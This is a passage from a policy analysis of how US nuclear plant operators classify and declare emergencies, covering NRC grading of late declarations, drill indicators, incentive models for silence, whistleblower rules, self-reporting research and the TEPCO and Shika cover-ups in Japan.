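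The diesel needed attention at first, but not after 02:21. The shift manager seems to have been waiting for a repair that would make an Alert look unnecessary, which Appendix E forbids. The delay didn't prevent anyone from protecting the public, but it would be excused only if the time had also been spent on necessary safety work. Under the 2015 colours, the result would be a white finding. Extra emergency staff also arrived late because of the late declaration, so their lateness would be included in the report but not graded separately.

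Small changes in the evidence would lead to a different result.

| What the inspector finds instead | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The diesel was close to failing until 02:44 and needed the shift manager's full attention | Probably no finding |
| The shift manager was busy because the company had left an essential post empty | A finding for the late Alert, and a separate grade for the staffing |
| The shift manager honestly believed that a second source was available, despite clear readings | White, unless there are mitigating factors |
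| Somebody changed the log to show a second source until 02:30 | White for the late Alert, plus an investigation of the false record |

The inspector can settle most of these questions because electrical equipment automatically records its operation. If the emergency had been a fire that only one person saw go out, the company's account might have been the only evidence.

### The problem of hindsight

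An inspector who reads the alarm printout after an event knows which alarm mattered, but the shift manager may have seen a hundred others in the same minute. People who know how an event ended tend to overestimate how obvious the outcome was at the time, so a review can be unfair to a crew that made a reasonable judgement.

The NRC limits this problem for emergency declarations by asking when an indication was available, which is usually on record. The 15 minutes may therefore begin before anybody has noticed the alarm. If they began only when somebody noticed, an inattentive crew would get more time than an alert one, and a reluctant crew could claim not to have looked.

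Hindsight is more of a problem when the inspector asks what the indication meant. A falling water level may seem clear evidence of a leak once everyone knows there was one. One way to reduce the bias would be to show a qualified operator from another plant the readings up to the minute in question and ask which action levels apply. This would take time and would be worth doing only in disputed cases, but it would be fairer than relying on an inspector who already knows how the event turned out.

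For long-standing faults in an emergency programme, the NRC counts from when the licensee "knew or should have known" about the fault. If an audit could have revealed a wrong alarm setting in March but the licensee didn't notice it until June, the NRC may count from March. Inspectors consider how easy the fault was to discover and how specific any earlier warning was. The NRC may also be lenient about an old engineering or design error, normally one more than three years old, if it has no reasonable link to the licensee's present performance. Without these limits, the NRC could conclude that the licensee should have found almost any fault sooner.

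### How licensees score their drills

Real emergencies are too rare to show whether every shift at every plant can classify one, so the NRC also relies on drills. It tracks the results with the Drill/Exercise Performance indicator. According to the NRC's *Reactor Safety—Emergency Preparedness* (2026), the indicator covers classifying the event, notifying outside authorities and recommending how to protect the public.

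Each time a drill requires one of these tasks, it counts as an opportunity. The licensee succeeds if it does the task accurately and on time. Under NEI's guideline, the indicator covers the last eight quarters:

Indicator = 100 × successful opportunities ÷ all opportunities

Opportunities in real emergencies count as well. A score of at least 90 per cent is green, a score below 90 but no lower than 70 per cent is white, and a score below 70 per cent is yellow. Suppose a plant has the following results over two years.

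| Task | Opportunities | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 50 | 42 | 84% |
| Notification | 100 | 98 | 98% |
| Recommendations to protect the public | 50 | 48 | 96% |
| Total | 200 | 188 | 94% |

The plant's score is well within the green band even though its staff got almost one classification in six wrong. The NRC warns inspectors that good results in two tasks can hide poor results in the third. The indicator also gives every opportunity the same weight. One more failed opportunity would lower this plant's score from 94 to about 93.5 per cent, whether it was a late Unusual Event declaration in a small drill or a missed General Emergency in real life.

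The licensee scores its own performance and sends the results to the NRC. Every two years, inspectors check the accuracy of the reported data. The NRC's *Exercise Evaluation* (2026) allots 80 to 85 hours for evaluating the exercise held every two years.

During the exercise, inspectors note the weaknesses they see but do not disclose them. The licensee then writes its own critique, and its senior managers review the conclusions. The inspectors wait until after that review to discuss what they saw and compare it with the licensee's critique. They also look for prompting, in which the people running the exercise nudge a participant towards the right answer, because this can hide a weakness.

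If staff classify the simulated emergency wrongly and the licensee identifies the error, the NRC normally issues no finding, but the failure still lowers the indicator and the licensee must fix its cause, typically within 90 days. If the licensee overlooks the error in a full-scale exercise, it can receive a white finding. It may also receive a green finding for overlooking a weakness behind a correct answer, such as staff choosing the right class based on bad information.

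Because the licensee doesn't know what the inspectors saw, its safest course is to report every mistake it can find. This lets the NRC test the company's candour as well as its skill, but only when inspectors are present. They see the exercise held every two years and a few smaller activities, while a licensee may earn most of its score in drills that nobody from the NRC attended. A lenient evaluator in those drills could count a slightly late classification as a success without much risk.

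The NRC can require another exercise if the first was not a fair test, for example because the licensee had recently practised much of the same scenario with the same staff, or because the scenario gave staff no chance to show the necessary skills. Licensees must also vary their scenarios over an eight-year cycle. Without such rules, staff might score well only because they had memorised the answers.

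### Skill and willingness

Drills are good evidence of whether staff know the action levels, can find the right readings and can fill in a notification form within 15 minutes. A crew that can't classify an emergency in a simulator is unlikely to do better in a real one. Drills can also reveal confusing procedures and staffing gaps before a real emergency.

Drill scores are much weaker evidence that staff will declare an emergency when doing so has unwelcome consequences. In a drill, everyone expects an emergency, and staff usually score well by declaring one. Nobody has to wake the chief executive or explain the declaration to reporters. In a real event, the shift manager may be almost sure that the problem will be over in ten minutes, and may know that the last manager to declare faced weeks of questions.

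From 2000 to 2009, high drill scores coincided with late declarations, which fits this distinction but doesn't prove it. The mismatch could come from reluctance to declare, or from real events being messier than scripted ones.

More realistic drills could narrow the gap. A scenario might include an ambiguous reading, or a colleague playing a senior manager who urges the crew to wait for one more test. Some drills could end without any emergency, so that declaring is not always the right answer. Such drills would show whether a shift manager knows how to resist pressure, a skill people can practise. But participants would still know that declaring in a drill had no bad consequences for them, so even a perfect score would reveal little about what they would do when it did.

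## Incentives to declare and to stay silent

In a real event, unlike in a drill, declaring an emergency costs the company money and draws attention to it. The shift manager knows this, so both have a reason to stay silent. But a company that stayed silent may have had another reason.

### Four kinds of silence

Suppose a plant has been losing 12 gallons of coolant a minute for half an hour, and nobody has found the source. Its emergency action level for untraced leakage is 10 gallons a minute for 15 minutes, so this is an Unusual Event, but the licensee has declared nothing. At least four situations in the control room could explain this.

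| Kind | What the shift manager thinks and does | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Applies the 25-gallon limit for leaks with a known source, and believes there is no emergency | Training and clearer procedures |
| Hesitation under uncertainty | Suspects a faulty flow reading and waits for somebody to recalculate it | Better instruments and a firm deadline |
| Strategic delay | Believes the plant has met the level, but hopes a repair will stop the leak before anyone asks | A good chance of discovery, with a penalty |
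| Concealment | Knows the plant has met the level, and writes in the log that staff traced the leak | Independent records and colleagues who will talk |

In all four cases, people outside the plant see only that the licensee has not declared an emergency. The same person can also drift from one case to another. A shift manager who honestly doubts a reading at minute 5 may be making excuses by minute 20 without having decided to delay.

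The action levels themselves can also contain honest errors. At Calvert Cliffs in Maryland, staff replaced some radiation monitors and miscalculated the readings that should trigger an Alert, a Site Area Emergency or a General Emergency. A shift manager who followed those levels exactly could have chosen the wrong emergency class. The NRC's *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Reactor Licensees* records an October 2014 white finding for the miscalculation.

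Under the Enforcement Policy that the NRC (2025) issued in August, a violation is wilful if it is deliberate or shows careless disregard for the requirements. A shift manager who suspects that a leak is over the limit and avoids asking for the number could therefore be in the same legal category as one who falsifies the log. In a 2025 vote on the policy, one NRC commissioner cited wilful violations and a licensee's good-faith discovery as an example of cases that deserve very different treatment.

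Under the policy, the NRC does not normally cite a licensee for failing to report an event that the licensee didn't know about, but it normally does if the licensee knew the facts and failed to realise that it had to report them. This rule is fair to licensees that could not have known, but it also gives licensees a reason not to look too closely at their own records. The duty to declare an emergency is stricter, because the 15 minutes start when an indication is available, even if nobody has noticed it.

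### What a declaration costs

A declaration brings publicity. Nuclear News mentioned even the brief battery fire at Quad Cities, though a fire that small in an ordinary factory would probably not have made the news.

Under the NRC's definitions, declaring one of the higher emergency classes also mobilises staff. The company has to pay the people it calls in at night, even if the problem is over by the time they arrive.

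Declaring an emergency also draws regulatory attention. NRC inspectors following up the event read logs and interview staff, and they may find faults unrelated to the emergency.

The largest possible cost of declaring an emergency is a shutdown. A declaration doesn't itself require one, but it may lead the NRC to examine the plant sooner. Under its Enforcement Policy, the agency can demand a shutdown if a violation means the public no longer has adequate protection, or raises serious doubts about the licensee's ability to provide it. Even a short shutdown is expensive, since a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns about $960,000 a day at an illustrative price of $40 per megawatt-hour.

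However, only what the company loses by declaring should count as a reason to stay silent. If a storm has already cut the power lines and shut down the reactor, the company loses the same output whether or not it declares an emergency. A company saves the most by staying silent when the plant still looks normal from outside, which is also when other people are least likely to discover the emergency.

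A shift manager who is unsure which emergency class applies can't simply choose the higher one to be safe. Declaring too high a class can lead to injuries in an unnecessary evacuation and to an NRC finding. County officials may also respond more slowly after repeated false alarms.

### What silence costs if someone finds out

The usual penalty for a missed declaration is a finding, and one rated white or worse normally brings extra inspections. Fines are less common. The NRC does not normally fine a power plant for a violation connected with a finding unless the violation had actual consequences, such as core damage or a failure during a General Emergency that stops outside authorities from protecting the public. The agency can also consider fines for violations that are wilful or that interfere with its oversight, such as failing to make a required report.

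For the cases it handles this way, the policy lists failures to classify and declare an emergency promptly as examples of violations at its three highest severity levels. The amounts below are the base fines for power reactors.

| Emergency the licensee failed to declare promptly | Severity level | Base fine |
|---|---|---|
| General Emergency | I | $360,000 |
| Site Area Emergency | II | $288,000 |
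| Alert | III | $180,000 |

The NRC can waive the base fine or double it, up to a legal maximum. PRIA's *Nuclear Regulator Freezes Fines Despite Inflation in 2026* puts that maximum at $372,240 per violation per day. The NRC's *Adjustment of Civil Penalties for Inflation for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) announced that the agency had dropped that year's inflation increase. The NRC (2026) also revised the Enforcement Policy in February, but its notice does not mention the emergency examples among the changes.

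These sums are small for a nuclear company, so fines alone would do little to deter a utility from staying silent. The base fine for a missed Alert equals the value of about four and a half hours of output from the reactor in the earlier example. The fines the NRC proposes are smaller still on average. In 2025, it proposed 12 fines totalling $203,400, or about $17,000 each, and two of the 12 cases involved wilfulness, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026). These figures cover every kind of licensee, many of them much smaller than a power company, so they do not show what a utility would pay for hiding an emergency.

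The NRC can also suspend or revoke a licence, which would cost far more than any fine. A company caught hiding an emergency also gets more damaging publicity than if it had declared it.

Other nuclear companies may apply pressure too, because a disaster at one plant can lead to new rules for all of them. After Three Mile Island, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which evaluates each plant using teams that include staff from other plants. It keeps its ratings confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell how much a late declaration would count against a company.

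### A simple model of the decision

A simple model can represent these losses. Let D be the operator's loss from declaring, P the penalty for a missed declaration, and q the chance that somebody discovers the missed declaration. Let p be the operator's estimate of the probability that the plant has met an action level.

Declaring costs D whatever the truth turns out to be. Silence costs P only if the plant has met the level and somebody finds out, so its expected cost is p × q × P. An operator who cared about nothing else would stay silent when:

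p × q × P < D

Suppose D is 3 and P is 10. These numbers, like all the others used with the model below, are illustrative and not estimates for any real plant.

| Chance of discovery (q) | Expected cost of silence | When the operator declares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9p | When p is above one third |
| 0.5 | 5p | When p is above three fifths |
| 0.2 | 2p | Never |

At q = 0.2, even an operator who is certain of the emergency expects to lose less by staying silent (2) than by declaring (3). The penalty would have to exceed 15 for that operator to declare.

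A complete loss of outside power on a weekday morning is probably similar to the case in the top row, because a resident inspector can see it and the breakers leave a record. A short fire at three in the morning may be closer to the case in the bottom row.

Some recent NRC decisions probably reduce q, including the 2026 cuts to inspections. In February 2026, *Enforcement Guidance Memorandum (EGM) 2025-002* (Pham, 2026) allowed NRC staff not to cite certain failures to make non-emergency reports. If plants make fewer of those reports, the NRC could discover fewer missed emergencies.

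The model also shows why precise action levels are useful. If the level is "one power source left for 15 minutes", p is close to 0 or 1, so the operator can't honestly claim much doubt. But p may be anywhere in between if the level depends on whether staff "have control" of the reactor, and an operator can later claim it was low.

The operator may also face a penalty, F, for declaring when the plant had not met the level. Declaring then costs D + (1 − p) × F. If F is 2 and q is 0.9, the operator waits until p is above five elevenths, or about 0.45, instead of one third. Punishing false alarms therefore also delays some correct declarations.

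The most important omission is the harm that silence can do to the public and the plant. Suppose that failing to declare a real emergency causes 30 units of harm on average, because nobody outside the plant prepares. For everyone together, declaring is worthwhile when 30p is greater than 3, which means when p is above 0.1. But the operator in the top row of the table waits until p is above one third. When p is between 0.1 and one third, staying silent is better for the operator but worse for everyone else.

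Some of that harm would fall on the company, since a declaration brings people and equipment that might save its reactor. If the company itself bore 10 of the 30 units, its expected loss from silence at q = 0.2 would be 12p instead of 2p. It would then declare when p was above one quarter, instead of never. Self-interest should therefore prompt declarations most reliably in accidents that threaten the reactor. It is much less reliable in small events, which make up most of the record.

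The model also treats the decision as a single choice, while a real shift manager can reconsider every minute. If the leak stops at minute 14, the plant never meets an emergency level that requires the leak to last 15 minutes. This makes waiting more attractive than in the model, and waiting is often legitimate before the deadline. The model also uses the same penalty for an honest error and a lie, though the NRC would treat them very differently.

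### The company and the shift manager

The model describes a single operator, but the company and the shift manager have different incentives. If nobody discovers a missed declaration, the company keeps nearly all the savings. The shift manager gets little more than a quieter night and takes a personal risk.

With a few exceptions, the NRC acts against unlicensed individuals only for deliberate misconduct. It can also act against a licensed reactor operator for an unintentional violation, and it normally posts such actions on its website. It usually takes them only for violations that affected or could have affected safety or security, and it typically spares employees whose mistakes came from poor training or procedures. A shift manager who ignored a clear reading would therefore be more likely to face action than one whose company had supplied the wrong form.

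The company can't easily blame one employee. The NRC can be lenient about a wilful violation by a low-level employee if the company found it, reported it promptly and took serious action. But its policy counts anyone with an operator's licence as a company official, so this leniency would not normally cover a lie by a shift manager, who holds such a licence.

With these incentives, a shift manager may be more willing to declare than the company would like. If the shift manager loses only 1 by declaring, with P still at 10 and q at 0.9, they declare when p is above one ninth. But the company influences the size of that loss. If the last person to declare an unnecessary Alert lost a promotion, the next shift manager may expect to lose 10 by declaring and so never declare, even if nobody in management has ordered anyone to stay silent.

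Conversely, a company may sincerely want early declarations while a shift manager delays one out of embarrassment, perhaps because the manager's own mistake started the emergency. Lowering the company's penalty would do little to change the manager's mind. Angelucci and Han, who study corporate crime, treat leniency for a firm and leniency for its employees as separate policy choices. They observe that schemes for corporate reporting often also protect the employees involved, while schemes for employees who report are rare.

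### Employees who disclose

A shift manager rarely works alone, and anyone else in the control room might tell the NRC about an undeclared emergency. If five people know about it and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. In the model with D at 3 and P at 10, an operator facing this chance would declare when p is above about 0.45. Real colleagues do not decide independently, though. They may be friends or share the blame, and if one keeps quiet the others may do the same.

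Federal rules are meant to make disclosure safer for employees. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Employee protection* (2011), section 50.7, bars licensees and their contractors from retaliating against employees for protected activities, whether by firing them or by changing their pay or working conditions. The NRC's *10 CFR 50.7, "Employee Protection"* (1984) listed reporting possible violations to the agency as an example of a protected activity. The eCFR's *Employee protection* contains a similar ban for plants licensed under Part 52.

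The NRC may reduce or waive the penalty for retaliation if the company finds and corrects the problem itself, or if it settles the employee's complaint early. A settlement does not normally lead to this leniency if the company punished someone for going directly to the NRC. This exception supports employees who report directly, who matter most when managers are hiding an emergency. It can't protect them from colleagues who stop talking to them, or from a manager who finds another excuse to hold back a promotion.

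The person who knows most about a concealed emergency may also have helped to conceal it. The NRC's *Enforcement Manual Change Notice* (2026) announced new guidance in July on penalties for individuals who make allegations but have also engaged in deliberate misconduct. If the NRC punishes them as severely as everyone else, they have little reason to come forward. But with complete immunity, someone could falsify a log knowing that a later confession would cancel the punishment.

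### Why a lower penalty for reporting can work

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) explains how a regulator can reduce fines for violations that people report themselves without encouraging more violations.

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 companies have broken a rule. The regulator investigates 200 of the 1,000, catches 20 violators, and fines each of them 10. Before the regulator chooses which companies to investigate, each violator has a one-in-five chance of being fined, so its expected fine is 2.

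The regulator now offers a fine of just under 2 to any company that reports its own violation. All 100 violators accept, because reporting is slightly cheaper than risking an investigation. Breaking the rule still costs about 2, so the rule deters violations almost as well as before. But the regulator now has to investigate one in five of just the 900 companies that stayed silent, or 180 instead of 200.

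A second benefit, according to Kaplow and Shavell, is that companies that report face a guaranteed penalty instead of a chance of a larger one. This is better for people who dislike risk, even when the average penalty is the same.

The arrangement works only if the regulator keeps investigating companies that stay silent, because otherwise companies would have no reason to report. The lower fine for those that report must also be large enough to deter them from breaking the rule in the first place.

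The NRC has a similar provision in its rules on fines. For a serious, wilful or repeated violation, the agency considers whether the licensee found the problem itself and whether it corrected it promptly and thoroughly. A licensee that did both normally pays nothing, while one that did neither normally pays twice the base fine. Morgan Lewis' *SECY-24-0009 Explained* (2025) reports that the latest revision clarified how the NRC credits licensees for these steps. In 1998, the NRC was already describing "greater incentives for strong self-monitoring" as an aim of its policy.

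But the incentive is weak for a first missed Alert that the NRC handles under this system. If the violation was not wilful and the licensee has had no other recent serious enforcement action, the NRC considers only how well the licensee corrected the problem. A licensee that found its own mistake and one that waited for an inspector to find it could therefore both avoid a fine. The NRC could strengthen the incentive by giving licensees that come forward some advantage, such as a shorter follow-up inspection.

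### Where declaring an emergency is different

Kaplow and Shavell's theory is about people who report their own wrongdoing, but a licensee can declare an emergency without having broken any rule. If a tornado touches down inside the fence, there is no violation to deter, so the best penalty for declaring is zero. The NRC should also try to limit the other burdens of an honest declaration, though some, such as calling in staff, are unavoidable because they are the purpose of the declaration.

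Some emergencies begin with a violation, such as neglected maintenance that starts a fire. Declaring the emergency may lead inspectors to the neglect, so the company has more to lose by declaring. The theory is more useful here, because the NRC could reduce the penalty for the maintenance failure in return for a prompt declaration. It shouldn't forgive the failure completely, or companies would have less reason to do the maintenance.

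An emergency declaration is also more urgent than a company's report of an old violation, which mainly saves the regulator the work of finding it. The declaration warns people who may need to shelter or leave within the hour, and if the NRC discovers the emergency a month later, it is too late to warn them. The person responsible for declaring also may not know whether the plant has met an action level, so the NRC needs that person to judge the plant's condition accurately as well as be willing to declare.

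The theory fits best when a licensee discovers afterwards that it missed an emergency. The licensee is then reporting its own failure, the danger is over, and the NRC might never have found out. A lower penalty for self-reporting would do little harm to safety and could encourage licensees to look harder for missed emergencies.

### Duty and training in the first 15 minutes

Many people who have worked in a control room would probably object that no shift manager multiplies p, q and P while alarms are sounding. The shift manager has a list of action levels, has practised using it many times, and takes pride in getting it right. On this view, a trained person follows the procedure in the first 15 minutes and thinks about the consequences for the company later, if at all.

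For clear action levels, this is probably right. Staff have little time to scheme, and a false explanation would have to match the alarm printouts and the accounts of several witnesses. The NRC also blamed the late declarations of 2000 to 2009 on procedures, staffing and mistakes. Practising the duty until it is routine may protect the public better than a larger fine, since a fine influences only someone who is thinking about it.

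Incentives can influence a declaration long before the first alarm. The company decides how many people work at night, how much they train, and how it treats someone who declares an emergency that turns out to be minor. A shift manager who has seen a colleague suffer for declaring may find it easier to believe that a worrying reading is an instrument fault, and could wait too long without feeling dishonest.

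Duty and training are also weaker safeguards after the first few minutes. If an emergency lasts for hours, more senior people take over the classification, and they have time to consider the company's reputation and talk to its lawyers. So do the managers who later decide whether to withdraw a notification or search the records for a missed emergency.

If plants declared emergencies only out of professional duty, the chance of discovery would not affect their decisions. They would declare similar doubtful events as often on a Sunday night as on a Tuesday morning with a resident inspector in the building. A fair comparison would have to account for differences in the work done at those times, since daytime tests and repairs can cause events.

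## Evidence on how fully operators report

The main studies of nuclear compliance look at violations, shutdowns and incident reports, which are only indirect evidence about emergencies. None compares declarations made on Sunday nights with those made on Tuesday mornings. In all of them, researchers could count only the failures that somebody found.

### What a low count can mean

The NRC found 13 late or missing declarations between 2000 and 2009. The true number depends on what share of them the NRC detected. The detection rates in the table below are illustrative, and the last column assumes that plants declared 32 emergencies a year, as they did in 2013.

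| Share of failures detected | True number of failures | Compared with declared emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 14 | 5% |
| 50% | 26 | 8% |
| 20% | 65 | 20% |

The same 13 cases fit an industry that rarely fails and an industry that fails about a fifth of the time.

The NRC probably detects late declarations much more reliably than missing ones. A licensee that declares late has told the agency that something happened, and NRC inspectors later check whether the licensee classified the event properly. An emergency that nobody declared may never get that review. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the NRC audits only about 5 per cent of the activities at nuclear plants. Inspectors concentrate on what matters most, and some emergencies are hard to hide, so this figure doesn't mean that the agency misses 95 per cent of undeclared emergencies.

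The number of findings can also be low because inspectors hold back. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a polemic by the Washington watchdog group POGO, cites a 1993 report by the NRC's Inspector General in which inspectors said they were dissuaded from finding violations. That complaint is more than 30 years old and is weak evidence about inspectors today, but it is a reason not to treat the number of findings as a simple measure of how plants behave.

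### Estimating the violations that inspectors miss

GAO counted 12,170 safety violations that NRC inspectors found from fiscal year 1981 through 1986, or about 2,000 a year. *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Feinstein 1989) used data from more than 1,000 NRC inspections to try to account for the violations that inspectors miss.

Feinstein used a Poisson model, a standard way to describe counts of separate events, and a simpler model with only two possible outcomes. Feinstein extended both to allow for violations that the inspector missed, and for violations that lasted from one inspection to the next.

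Inspection records alone can't show how many violations a plant commits, because they include only the ones the inspector notices. If a plant commits λ violations in a period and the inspector notices each one with probability d, the inspector records λ × d violations on average. An average of six could mean that the plant commits eight violations and the inspector notices three-quarters of them, or that it commits 30 and the inspector notices a fifth.

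Differences between inspectors help to separate how often violations occur from how often inspectors detect them. Suppose one inspector records six violations per visit and another records three at otherwise identical plants. The second inspector must be missing at least half of the violations. But the first may be missing some too, and the comparison gives only the ratio between their detection rates. Violations that persist between visits add some information, because when one inspector finds a fault that an earlier one overlooked, researchers know it was missed. To estimate the total number of violations, researchers still have to make assumptions about factors the data don't record.

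Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque (2017) object in *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety* that Feinstein's results depend crucially on those statistical assumptions, which they call "rather arbitrary" because economic theory does not support them. If they are right, Feinstein's method is more trustworthy for comparing inspectors than for estimating how many violations no inspector found.

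Feinstein did not study emergency declarations, and missed declarations are probably harder to detect than the violations in the data. A badly maintained valve stays that way until somebody looks at it, so a second inspector can find it if the first misses it, but an undeclared fire is over in minutes, and inspectors must then rely on records and people's memories.

Differences between inspectors matter a good deal when a site has only two resident inspectors. Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen (2024), in *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*, found that the NRC assigns less experienced inspectors to plants farther from its regional offices. Those plants had more safety incidents, and their employees were less well trained for emergencies. In a later version, Amore and colleagues (2025) estimated that doubling an inspector's experience raises a plant's emergency training scores by 0.3 percentage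 points. That is only three extra successes per 1,000 attempts, though they equate it with about $1.2 billion a year in avoided revenue losses for the industry. Training scores, like drill scores, are evidence more of skill than of willingness to declare an emergency.

### Reactors that changed owners

From the late 1990s, many American states stopped setting electricity prices, and regulated utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies. An independent owner sells power at market prices and loses revenue for every hour a reactor is off. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety.

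Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this with a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change at reactors that utilities sold with the change at those they kept. For example, if unsafe events fell from 10 to 5 at the sold reactors and from 10 to 7 at the kept ones, the estimated effect of the sale would be a reduction of 2. The other 3 would be attributed to a trend that affected both groups.

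Safety improved after the sales. In an article for the London School of Economics, Hausman (2014) reported reductions in fires, escalated enforcement actions, workers' radiation exposure and "initiating events", which are unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction. The individual estimates were imprecise because such events are rare. The reactors were also running more during this improvement. The economists Davis and Wolfram had found that the same sales raised generation by 10 percentage points.

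The new owners may simply have reported less. The measure of initiating events is the hardest to distort in this way, because an emergency shutdown changes the plant's electrical output, which people outside the company can see. The other measures are easier to distort. An owner might not report a small fire, and the NRC takes enforcement action only over violations it knows about, so the numbers of fires and enforcement actions could both fall because the owner reported less.

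The measure that is hardest to fake, initiating events, is also the one that other researchers have challenged. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they saw as problems in the data and methods and found a much smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant without 2008 and 2009. Hausman replied in the same volume of the journal. The two sides disagree about whether safety improved, but neither found that it got worse.

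Hausman suggests that the new owners managed and maintained their plants better because a long shutdown would cost them so much. An owner with more to lose from a shutdown has a stronger reason to prevent emergencies, but also a stronger reason not to report one that has happened. The number of shutdowns reflects only the first incentive. Hausman also warns that the result depends on a strict regulator with the power to close unsafe plants, and that it may not hold at a plant whose owner expects to close it soon.

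### Local monitoring in France

The French study by Bizet and colleagues comes closest to measuring how honestly operators report. French plant managers must report any event that meets criteria set by the national safety authority, and managers at each plant decide fairly quickly whether an event qualifies. Since 2006, each French department (a unit of local government) with a nuclear plant has had to fund a local commission that monitors it. The commission can't punish anyone, but it typically meets the managers two or three times a year, receives a list of reported events, informs residents and, if it can afford to, hires independent experts.

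The commissions' budgets ranged from €4,000 to €198,000 a year, so the researchers could ask whether managers reported more events when the local commission had more money. They had data on 50 of France's 58 reactors for various years between 2008 and 2015.

A department might give its commission more money because it was already worried about the plant. The researchers therefore used errors in the departments' revenue forecasts, which can change a commission's budget but have no obvious connection to events inside a reactor.

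The second problem was that a rise in reports could mean more candour or more accidents. To tell these apart, the researchers looked separately at automatic shutdowns and unplanned uses of safeguard systems, which managers cannot hide. These events made up only about one of the 13 that an average reactor reported each year. The researchers also looked at how reliably the reactors ran. They found no significant improvement in safety, but managers complied more fully with the reporting rules where commissions were better funded. An extra €2,000 a year in funding raised compliance by about 1 per cent.

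That is a large effect for a committee with no formal power. If it held across a €50,000 difference in budgets, compliance would rise by about a quarter. That is possible only if managers had been reporting at most four-fifths of the events they should have.

This result needs some caution because it changed sign between drafts, so it is sensitive to how the researchers analysed the data. An earlier conference abstract, Bizet's *Fostering nuclear safety through local monitoring*, found the opposite pattern, with significantly fewer reports where commissions had larger budgets. The later working paper by Bizet and colleagues, which uses records going back to 1978, again found that monitoring increased compliance with little or no direct effect on safety. Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque (2022) published the study in the *Journal of Environmental Economics and Management*.

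Most of the French events were also much less severe than an American emergency, and a manager who leaves out a minor deviation might still declare an emergency for a serious fire. Even so, the study suggests that professional duty alone doesn't ensure full reporting, because the amount of reporting apparently varied within France even though the duty to report was the same everywhere.

### Environmental self-reporting

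Researchers have more data on pollution, where violations are common. The US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy offers lower penalties to companies that disclose their own violations. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) examines which facilities used the policy. Facilities were more likely to disclose if they had recently faced an inspection or enforcement action, or if the agency had singled them out for closer scrutiny.

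This fits the idea that a higher chance of discovery encourages honesty. But regulators don't choose whom to inspect at random, and the facilities they choose may have more violations to disclose.

*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to self-policing later improved their compliance. Regulators meanwhile inspected these companies less. The reduction was justified on average, but it also gives a less honest company a reason to disclose a minor violation so that it will be inspected less.

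The evidence conflicts on whether surveillance or punishment matters more. The Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else* describes later work by Short and Toffel in which regulators' surveillance did more than threats to make companies keep their promises to police themselves. Bizet and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Telle (2013) in which penalties aimed at particular firms increased self-reporting but more frequent audits did not. The model of the decision to declare multiplies the chance of discovery by the penalty, so in that model more audits would achieve little if the penalty were small.

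Bizet and colleagues also cite a trial by Duflo and colleagues (2013), in which removing auditors' conflicts of interest reduced violations. The trial is better evidence for the NRC's rules on its resident inspectors' social lives than for any particular number of inspection hours.

Like Kaplow and Shavell's theory, these findings apply best to a licensee that finds a missed emergency in its old records.

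### TEPCO's falsified inspection records

Japan has the clearest cases of what can happen when verification is weak. In August 2002 its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), announced that the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had falsified inspection records in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The Japan Times' *Koizumi, Hiranuma blast Tepco over alleged nuclear hazard coverup* (2002) reported that TEPCO had listed 29 suspect records about cracks or signs of cracks inside 13 reactors.

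The methods were simple. According to TEPCO's own summary of the cases, signs of cracks appeared in the English version of an inspection report but not in the Japanese one. In another case, somebody gave a false date for the discovery of cracks, and TEPCO had no record of the underwater welding that repaired three of them.

According to The Japan Times' *Agency named Tepco informant* (2002), NISA found no problem with 14 of the 29 reports and attributed them to differences of technical opinion between TEPCO and its American contractor, General Electric. The most serious cases included cracks in the core shrouds (the steel cylinders around the fuel) of five reactors at TEPCO's two Fukushima plants.

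This came to light because a General Electric employee informed the ministry in charge of NISA in mid-2000, not through the regulator's inspections. NS Energy reports that the ministry then took no public action for two years. NISA could not at first confirm the allegations because TEPCO had destroyed records and repaired the equipment, according to sources cited in Modern Power Systems' *More utilities drawn into inspection scandal*. After NISA asked General Electric for details, the company told TEPCO in May 2002 that there might be 24 more cases. NISA had also given TEPCO the informant's name, which probably discouraged others from coming forward.

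Japan had no outside inspection of the same equipment. The government left utilities responsible for parts it did not consider related to safety, and the minister, Takeo Hiranuma, promised to re-examine that arrangement. In 2003 all 17 of TEPCO's reactors were temporarily out of service, according to a Los Angeles Times report quoted by Tokyo Progressive.

NISA also asked the other power companies to survey their own records. Their interim reports in November 2002 covered only the previous three years of voluntary inspections, a limit Nuke Info Tokyo complained about in *Revelation of Endless N-damage Cover-ups*.

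### The chain reaction at Shika

That survey was unlikely to find the most serious event concealed at the Shika plant on Japan's west coast, because the event happened a few months too early and was not an inspection result. On 18 June 1999, during a long outage, staff at Hokuriku Electric's Shika 1 reactor were preparing a test. Japan Press Weekly's *Nuclear reactor's criticality accident covered up* (2007) reports that three of the reactor's 89 control rods, which stop the nuclear chain reaction, moved out of place. The chain reaction restarted and continued for 15 minutes. The lids of both the reactor vessel and the containment vessel were off at the time, according to CNIC, a Japanese group critical of nuclear power.

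The plant's manager decided not to tell the government. Japan Press Weekly (2007) reports that an operator telephoned an engineer at Hitachi, which made the reactor, to ask about the reactor's condition, so at least one outsider may have known something.

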